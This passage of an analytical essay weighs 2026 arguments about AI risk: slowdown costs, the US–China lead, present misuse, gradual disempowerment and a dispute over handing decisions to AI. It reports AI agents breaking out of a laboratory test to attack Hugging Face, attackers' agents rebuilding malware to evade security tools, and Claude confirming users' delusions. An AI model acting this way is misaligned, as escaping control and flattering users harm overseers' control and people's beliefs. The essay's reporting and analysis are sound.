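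Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, takes nearly the opposite view from LeCun. TheWrap quoted him as saying that the remaining gaps between AI and people "are no longer intelligence" but specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. He said he realised this in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began solving the hardest problems in an American school mathematics competition. His main recent example is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reported that mathematicians were still checking it. A confirmed proof would be very hard to reconcile with the idea that these models only repeat familiar patterns. It would be weaker evidence about LeCun's world models, because a mathematician can work without knowing how a stack of cans falls.

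A better test would be whether AI can work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Marcus proposed this test in 2022, among others, when he challenged Elon Musk to a bet about what AI would be unable to do by 2029. If a system built around a language model could do it, including finding the pans and coping when the oven broke, LeCun and Marcus would have a much weaker case.

Until then, their objections give some reason to expect a takeover later than Christiano does, but little reason to relax about AI that already exists. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without human-level intelligence or perfect reliability, and Wiener's 1960 argument applies to any machine that acts too fast for people to correct it. An agent that fails unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions may even need closer supervision than a reliable one.

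### What a delay would cost

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, said in September 2026 that AI development should proceed "as fast as we can", a few days after Amodei's first essay on pacing (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026). He resigned on 12 November during a scandal that raised questions about Nvidia's business with China, and the board reinstated him 11 days later (Dotson, *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026). By 2 December he was again calling for faster development, at an Nvidia conference, according to the Financial Times (*Huang urges faster AI development in first public appearance since Nvidia crisis*, 2026).

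Jensen Huang made his fullest case on 14 September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Soha's *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế* reported that he distinguished faults that have occurred from forecasts of doom. He said engineers can find the cause of a fault, fix it and prevent a repeat with isolated test environments and independent checks, similar to financial audits. He argued that forecasts of doom have no scientific basis, and cited past predictions that AI would replace radiologists and quickly take over 90 per cent of programming.

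The record of those predictions is mixed. Hospitals still employ radiologists ten years after Hinton said to stop training them. But Amodei said in June that models were already writing most of the code at major AI companies, so the forecast about programming was wrong mainly about timing.

Huang's own forecast is more extreme than most of those he criticises. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quoted him as giving AI doomsday "a 0% chance". Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, pointed out that he had said in August that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks can be consistent, because a company might lose control of its agents without ending the world. But a probability of zero needs at least as much evidence as one of 10 per cent, and engineers' record of fixing past faults is not enough.

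Whether a slowdown would save lives overall depends on how likely extinction is, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that advanced AI would save 20 million lives a year, about a third of all deaths worldwide, and that a slowdown postponed this by one year. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, 400 times as many. Counting only people alive now, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 400, or a quarter of a percentage point. If the chance is 5 per cent, the median answer in the AI Impacts surveys, the extra year would have to remove more than a twentieth of that risk. If it is zero, as Huang says, any delay would lose lives and save none.

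The calculation probably overstates the harm of a delay. Companies could keep applying existing models to medicine while they held back the next generation, and drug regulators would still need years to approve a new treatment. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the harm is smaller still, because hospitals that need many years to make use of existing models lose little when the next one comes late. It is therefore hard to argue both that AI will spread slowly and that every month of delay at the frontier is a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor would also distrust the calculation itself, since they argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, an objection that applies equally to Huang's figure of zero.

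Huang also told the summit that AI improving AI was ordinary engineering that combined familiar methods, and that it took place inside laboratories, separately from the strict checks a product passes before release. He may be right that the methods are familiar, but a familiar method can still run faster than people can follow. His point about laboratories does not account for the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a laboratory's own test. His case would look stronger if developers found the causes of July's attack and more capable agents then stopped breaking out, and much weaker if the same faults kept returning after each repair.

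### The lead over China

President Trump telephoned Huang while Huang was on stage at the summit. According to Soha, Trump said that AI would not take over the world and that data centres would bring jobs and investment for 25 years. The blogger Alberto quotes him summing up his objection to a slowdown as "whoever wins AI wins". The argument is that if China leads, it will gain military and economic power that America can't win back. Trump does not treat the technology as harmless, though. TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington state, reported that he had chosen a voluntary scheme in which US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release.

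The effect of a delay depends on the size of America's lead. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said in November that the best Chinese models were eight to ten months behind the American frontier, as The Ringer's *The Biggest Lie in the Jensen Huang Story* (2026) reported. If the length of task a model can complete, which is METR's measure of capability, doubles every four months, the best American models can complete tasks roughly four to six times as long as the best Chinese models can. Even if every American developer matched Anthropic's six-week delay and no Chinese developer slowed down, the delay would use up less than a fifth of the eight-to-ten-month lead, while a two-year delay would use up all of it.

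Buchanan also said that Chinese companies had trained all their frontier models on American chips, which they had smuggled, rented abroad or bought with Trump's permission. His claim that no Chinese model had ever been trained on Chinese chips went too far, because Huawei says it trained its Pangu models on its own chips. But if he is right about frontier models, Washington can influence China's pace as well as its own. The Ringer called the China argument for rapid development "a wild exaggeration, if not an outright lie", which is too strong because a lead of less than a year could disappear during a long pause.

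Huang draws a different lesson from the rivalry. In remarks prepared for a congressional interview on 1 December, he warned America not to "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. He argued that limits on American chip exports give Huawei a protected home market for developing rival products. He accepted that national security must set the boundaries of trade, and said that Nvidia had complied with export laws. The limits may well help Huawei in the long run, but in the meantime selling China better chips would shorten the lead that Trump wants to protect, and Nvidia would earn money from the sales.

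The argument from China would be much weaker if Chinese developers stayed eight to ten months behind while American companies slowed down, or if both countries accepted limits that each could check. It would be considerably stronger if a Chinese model trained on Chinese chips matched the best American models. Even then, being first would be worthwhile only if the winner could control what it had built.

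### Who would gain power

Like David Sacks, Huang suspects that people who ask for regulation want to hold back smaller rivals. In a January interview reported in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang wants the AI doom and a gloom to stop*, he asked why they were talking to governments about rules that would "suffocate startups". LeCun considers centralised control of AI a bigger danger than a takeover by AI. A law could avoid part of this problem by applying only to companies that spend very large sums on training, which would exempt start-ups that build apps on other companies' models. It would do less for a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would become subject to the rules just as it began to compete. If start-ups kept reaching the frontier under such a law, Huang's prediction would be wrong.

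Mark Zuckerberg would still leave safety to each company, ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported. Later that September, he gave as his reason that demand pushes companies to ensure safety, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Barmann replied in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (2026) that Meta was trying to catch up with its competitors. That may explain why Zuckerberg dislikes a slowdown, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about demand.

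Customer demand is a good check on AI companies when their customers are harmed. A bank whose AI assistant leaks account numbers will look for another supplier. Demand is less effective at protecting other people, because customers may keep paying for an excellent coding agent even after it has broken into a stranger's computers. Zuckerberg's argument therefore applies better to faulty products than to attacks on outsiders or a loss of control. It would be good evidence for his argument if companies whose agents attacked third parties then lost business to more careful rivals.

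## The case that present misuse gets too little attention

Since 2023, a group of researchers has argued that talk of superintelligence flatters the companies that build AI and draws attention away from people harmed by its misuse today, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger has turned into a nude with AI. She is not a customer of the company that made the AI, so she cannot put pressure on it by canceling a subscription.

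### What the critics object to

The 2023 pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, rejected the letter. DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, published their reply on 31 March.

They wrote that the signatories had worried about imaginary "powerful digital minds" while companies exploited workers, took data on a massive scale and concentrated power in a few hands. They said synthetic images and text were also making it harder to know what was true. They blamed longtermism, a school of ethics that gives great weight to people who may live in the far future. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

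Only part of the critics' complaint is about misuse. A company that underpays the workers who filter a model's worst outputs mistreats them, but it isn't misusing AI. A government could end AI fraud and AI-generated abusive images without addressing most of the complaint.

The critics' best argument is that talk of digital minds tempts people to trust a chatbot's answers uncritically and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. If a benefits office tells a claimant that "the AI" rejected her application, she may never ask who bought the system and decided how strict it should be. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate.

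They overstated one point when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms on their list, since they also praised its call for watermarks, which would help people tell real images from synthetic ones. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the wider argument later that year in a *Scientific American* article, *AI Causes Real Harm*.

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, made a related complaint in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He accepted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic sincerely believes his warnings, but argued that Amodei's proposals would let the industry design its own rules. Amodei had compared outside evaluators in AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission,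 the US consumer protection agency, use its existing powers to hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause.

Yann LeCun fears centralised control of AI because "it will mediate all of our information diet", as TVW quoted him. If most people get their news and advice through three or four assistants, the owners of those assistants can influence what nearly everyone reads. Neither his argument nor Karpf's depends on fear of extinction distracting people from present misuse. A few companies could still hold too much power even if the public worried equally about extinction and fraud.

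### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The claim about distraction is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists from the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

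The researchers assigned one group of participants to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of *The New York Times*.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, participants who read them should have rated those harms lower. The table shows how their ratings of these harms changed.

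| Study | Participants | What they rated | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| 2, May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2, May 2024 | The same | Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3, June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3, June 2024 | The same | Capability, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
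| 3, June 2024 | The same | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3, June 2024 | The same | Impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they tested many hypotheses at once, which makes a chance result more likely. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

Only one of the seven changes was a decrease. In the second study, people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have less impact, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. We would expect this decrease if reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, but it did not reappear when the researchers asked again in the third study, with more participants.

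The same headlines did lead people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. This gives some support to the critics' other complaint, that such stories inflate people's idea of what AI can do. But participants still thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones.

These experiments can show only so much because participants rate risks without having to choose between them. Someone can give both extinction and fraud nine out of ten. The critics are mostly worried about decisions that force a choice. A legislative committee with one free afternoon has to choose between hearings, and a foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on both alignment research and help for victims of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. Reading five headlines once also cannot reproduce the effect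 of years of news coverage on an editor deciding what to put on the front page.

Governments and funders addressed both present harms and existential risk in late 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October, five months after the one-sentence extinction statement, dealt with fraud, bias, privacy and lost jobs. At the British AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables about risks covered subjects related to existential risk. That same week, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Nobody knows what any of them would have done if the public had never heard about extinction.

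Extinction may also attract less public attention than other concerns about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern about AI rises when the topic is jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they have a stake in which messages work, but their finding is consistent with the Zurich experiments.

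### What the record of misuse can show

People could be neglecting misuse even if talk of extinction distracts nobody. Judging whether they are requires some idea of how much misuse there is. Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on press reports, so a rising total may mean more harm or just more interest from journalists. The databases also miss misuse that victims never detect, such as a phone call to a pensioner who doesn't learn that the voice was synthetic.

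AI companies can see misuse that reporters miss. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026, or roughly 16 a week. That figure includes only the accounts it caught, so better detection could raise it even if fewer people were breaking the rules.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an attack carried out in large part by AI agents. The company had detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Ten months after that report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this method had spread to every class of attacker its investigators had examined, including lone individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

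The September 2026 report covers cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and its AI agents rebuilt its tools whenever security products recognised them. In another, criminals broke into one software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Other people used Claude to run fake dating apps or watch dissidents. CyberScoop noted that some of the attackers were Chinese undergraduates. WDBO, a Florida radio station, noted that someone had asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful.

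Anthropic concluded that attackers no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated attacks. Bill Joy predicted something similar in 2000, when he feared that knowledge alone would let small groups cause mass destruction. Anthropic's cases involve theft, fraud and spying rather than mass destruction, but they suggest that skill is becoming less of a barrier.

The report is much better evidence that such attacks happen than of how common they are. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, which it says are not typical, and it cannot see crimes committed with other companies' models. One of the report's seven areas of harm is distillation, in which a rival trains a model on Claude's answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models.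 Such copying mainly harms Anthropic, although copies without safeguards could also endanger other people.

Anthropic tried to judge how much AI had increased the speed, scale and depth of each attack, but it had no similar group of attackers working without AI for comparison. Some of these criminals might have succeeded without AI, but more slowly.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Researchers have been able to make that comparison in biology. In a randomized trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks relevant to biological misuse. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group.

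If the researchers split the 153 people as evenly as possible, those percentages come to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The groups differ by only one person, so the trial gives no reason to think that AI made novices worse. It could also have missed a moderate benefit, because so few people in either group finished. But if the models had turned most beginners into competent laboratory workers, dozens of people in the AI group should have completed the sequence.

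The trial suggests that by the middle of 2025 AI had not closed the gap between knowing what to do in a laboratory and being able to do it. Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter protections against biological misuse in May 2025 was still reasonable, because nobody had this evidence at the time. The trial also does not settle whether the much more capable models of late 2026 help novices, or how much any model helps a trained biologist.

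The critics could use this result to argue that companies are guarding against the wrong misuse. Developers have put great effort into preventing a biological danger that a controlled trial failed to detect, while ordinary users were already making sexual images of real people.

### Grok and the European ban

Just before Christmas 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, a button for editing any picture posted there. Users soon began using it to remove the clothes from photographs of women and children, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. Their targets included Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch.

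Early in 2026 the European Commission said it was "very seriously looking" into complaints about sexual images of children. Ireland's Data Protection Commission then opened a formal inquiry into X, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*. Euronews (2026) reported that no single EU law specifically prohibited AI tools that generate fake nude images, so officials had to rely on a mix of privacy, content and transparency rules.

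The Commission had already proposed changes to the EU's AI Act, and lawmakers added a ban on offering AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced the political agreement on 7 May, and Parliament approved the changes in June. The ban applied to companies from 2 December, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

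The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported that the ban covers apps built for this purpose and also systems that companies sell without reasonable safety measures against such images. This matters because Grok is a general chatbot, and xAI could say it never intended the button for undressing anyone.

The first failure in this sequence was neglect. The European Parliament cites research finding that up to 95 per cent of online deepfakes are pornographic images made without consent. A developer about to let users edit strangers' photographs therefore had good reason to test for this use before release. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, said that Grok had allowed the images only "briefly", which suggests that limiting the feature required no scientific breakthrough. The speed of AI progress explains little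 of this failure, though competition may have encouraged xAI to release the feature early.

Lawmakers were slow in a different way. A little over 11 months passed between the button's release and the ban. That is quick for European legislation, and was possible only because a suitable bill was already under discussion, but it was far too late for someone whose picture spread across X in an afternoon. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through Parliament, told Euronews that policymakers had not necessarily underestimated AI but had lacked legal certainty. If he is right, this was a case of the pacing problem.

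Enforcement has started badly. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. UA.News reported that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities meant to enforce the AI Act, more than a year after the deadline. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But its guidelines on how the ban applies were still a draft, open for comment until January 2027. Some of these delays may be unavoidable in a new system, but countries don't need any advance in technology to appoint a regulator.

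Nothing in this sequence suggests that talk of extinction delayed the response. The package that contained the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). These systems include software that screens job applicants, and biased decisions by such software are among the present harms that people in Gebru's field study. The Commission said the package would simplify the rules and make Europe more competitive. In this case, at least, pressure to help business did more to delay protection than fear of superintelligence did.

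### Anthropic's hold on new models

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters article, reported that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the pause applies to some of these models and will last until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, quotes Amodei calling the setbacks "costly delays".

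This was not the first such delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quoted him. A company that gives up sales because it cannot yet detect misuse well enough is not ignoring misuse. However, Anthropic did announce Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Outsiders also cannot know how good detection must become before Anthropic releases the rest.

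Amodei announced the hold in an essay that was mostly about losing control of AI, so concern about the future and concern about present crime led to the same decision. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that this is usually the case. Cyberattacks are a clear example, because a system that detects an agent breaking into a bank is useful whether a criminal gave the order or the agent acted without authorization. The two concerns overlap less for abusive images, since a tool that undresses people in photographs doesn't need to be very intelligent and poses no danger of a takeover.

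The hold is also hard to reconcile with the worries of Karpf and LeCun. Keeping a powerful model from the public keeps it from criminals, but Anthropic can still use it. The company then decides who benefits from the most capable AI and when everyone else may have it. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting the standard for release, because the company that gains from the decision would no longer make it.

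Holding back new models also does little about the misuse Anthropic has already found. Apart from one case of distillation, everything in its September report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that were already on sale, rather than the more powerful Fable and Mythos. Criminals may have avoided the stronger models because of their safeguards or because fewer people could use them, and Anthropic may have missed some cases. Better detection would help the criminals' next victims only if Anthropic also applied it to the models already on sale.

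## The case that people could lose agency and purpose

Anthropic's detection systems look for people who break its rules, but people could lose agency and purpose even if everyone obeys those rules. They could lose much of their influence over society, and they could also be left without something worth doing.

A person can have purpose without much agency, and vice versa. A prisoner writing a novel has purpose but very little agency, and a lottery winner may be free to do anything but find nothing worth doing. A remedy for one loss may therefore do little for the other. If the state paid everyone a generous income, people would have years to write novels, but they might have no influence over the state.

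### Why institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without people. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. People can easily overlook how much this need protects them, because no society has ever been without it.

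In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People earn money by working, so companies compete to make things that workers want. If AI did the work more cheaply, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to care what workers wanted.

Competition could cause people to lose agency even if nobody wanted that. A firm that keeps people in charge of purchasing may lose business to a rival whose software decides faster. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff that do not apply to AI. If students expect software to take over accounting, fewer of them will train as accountants, which gives firms another reason to buy the software.

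Wages might not fall at first, so rising pay would be poor evidence that workers were safe. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified projection, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow while AI takes over some tasks and collapse before it has taken over all of them.

Governments could also come to need people less. Some states funded by oil revenue have little need to tax their citizens, and so less need to listen to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, which is a check on rulers that autonomous weapons would remove.

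The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. Such an ideology might survive if AI systems could spread it without people. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a volatile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and these became training data for later models. Even models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

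Each of these losses would make the others harder to reverse. Suppose AI puts most of a country out of work and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could then afford to live, but they would depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. The AI companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising against limits on AI, as tobacco companies did for decades against limits on smoking.

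In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but have little influence over what the economy produces or what the state does. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, as Hans Moravec warned, and humans could go extinct. The worse outcome is much less certain, because it requires governments to fail even at keeping their citizens alive.

People could lose agency and purpose even if no AI system disobeyed anyone. Bill Joy worried about a similar drift into dependence in 2000, but Kulveit and colleagues say more about why people might be unable to reverse it. Any firm or country that kept people in charge would be at a disadvantage, and might lose out to others that did not.

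### Ownership, votes and obedient AI

People who own shares in AI companies would still have an income after losing their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues accept this but cite an essay by Millidge arguing that ownership does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy was strong at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families stayed rich, though, so the example is better evidence for a loss of influence than for a loss of livelihood. Ownership would also not help workers who have no savings to invest.

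Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue but decide less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. A government that didn't need its citizens' work or taxes would also lose little by weakening their rights.

Norway is a counterexample to the comparison with oil states, since it earns huge sums from oil and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army. Its history suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth, but not that they could survive if the state didn't need people at all.

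Another hope is that developers will solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems do what their users intend. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not be enough, because the users would still compete with one another. Obedient AI systems at two rival haulage companies will help each company replace its drivers. Neither company wants a country where nobody can afford the goods it carries, but neither can prevent that alone.

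Obedient AI could also help the drivers, for instance by bargaining for them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests. But drivers without wages could afford less of this help than the companies, so someone else would have to pay for it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also considers whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue, and restrict AI systems from owning property. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to work mostly as stopgaps, because each one reduces profit, giving companies and countries a reason to evade it. That would make the limits hard to maintain, but they would not necessarily fail. Many countries banned child labour even though employers profited from it.

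*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because if people could no longer buy much and officials no longer understood the law, the country might struggle to finance new chip factories. A crisis could then stop the process and let people regain influence before the loss became permanent, though the crisis would be painful.

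Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of this is, but part of their argument can be checked against labour's share of national output, which should fall if AI is replacing workers. By their figures, that share had been remarkably stable for more than a century when they wrote in early 2025.

### What people already hand over to a chatbot

Some evidence about agency comes from private life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

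The researchers counted a conversation as disempowering if it made a person's beliefs less accurate, replaced the person's own value judgments, or led to actions that did not fit the person's values. Transcripts rarely show what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these effects. For example, if a user asks whether her boyfriend is manipulative and Claude says yes without questioning her account, she may come to believe something false.

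A small model first filtered out conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one step of a human's. That standard is lenient, because it counts a "moderate" rating as close to a "severe" one, so the rates Anthropic gave in its summary of the research are only approximate.

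| What Claude might distort | What counted as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

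Severe cases were rare, but at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which it might severely distort someone's beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

The researchers found signs of actual harm in a smaller number of conversations. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, and then regretted it. A typical complaint was "it wasn't me". Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and most of these users showed no regret.

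Sharma and colleagues also looked at a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgments that were not their own, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave favorable ratings.

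Companies that train models on people's ratings may therefore be rewarding the wrong answers. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common such replies were.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

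The study had no comparison group of people who took the same problems to a friend. A friend who heard only one side might also call a boyfriend manipulative. The study also looked at conversations one at a time, so it missed regret that came weeks later. It is still useful evidence about how people give up decisions. Anthropic noted that users asked Claude what to do and usually accepted the answer, so they were not passive victims of manipulation. Many could have made these decisions themselves, although some were in a crisis and less able to.

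### The dispute over a "handover"

In November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued publicly about how much of society's decision-making to give to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference. Altman also said that if curing cancer meant losing all agency, control and voice in the future, that was "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and wrote that AI should give everyone more agency, Common Dreams reported.

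Neither man named Anthropic, but three days after Wang's post, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that such remarks were aimed at a view common inside the company. According to her unnamed sources, some employees thought that people should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse. They compared this to self-driving cars, which they thought people should use if the statistics show they are safer.

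The comparison with self-driving cars works best when people agree about the goal. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, so crash statistics can show whether a person or a computer should drive. But a town's residents want different things when they decide whether to build a road through a forest, and statistics can't settle that disagreement. A passenger who dislikes self-driving cars can also go back to driving, while a society that had handed over its government might be unable to take it back.

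An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Dario Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The view is apparently not limited to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Mills it was "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety, though some who hold it don't want what they expect to happen.

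Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* includes his full post. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it leads to better and faster decisions. He argued that even if this were true, people should not give up self-government for efficiency, and that the same reasoning applies to government by AI.

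He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He called his view of automating such tasks mixed. He thought it could save many lives, but he wanted society to consider limits where AI builds its own successors or causes serious job losses. He also wanted people to be cautious about trusting AI's own work on alignment, and he expected them to keep some activities for themselves even if AI did them better.

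Amodei also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with him on this, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, an article by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, reports Amodei's denial alongside two of his earlier remarks. In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, he said people would "really want to turn it over" to AI where lives or safety were at stake. In late 2024, he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order people around.

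These remarks are less damaging in context. Mills explained that in 2024 the speaker was talking about scientific research, where an AI system might supervise people as a professor supervises students. Safety-critical cases could similarly mean tasks such as driving. Mills also quoted the speaker as saying there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

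Another passage she cited is harder to reconcile with his denial. In his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he presented this as only one possibility and said the AI's judgments could derive from human values.

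Amodei's denial is good evidence of his own position on government, since he has argued for democratic control of AI in several essays, but it doesn't disprove the report about his employees. Axios told Castro that it stood by the story, but outsiders can't check what the unnamed sources said.

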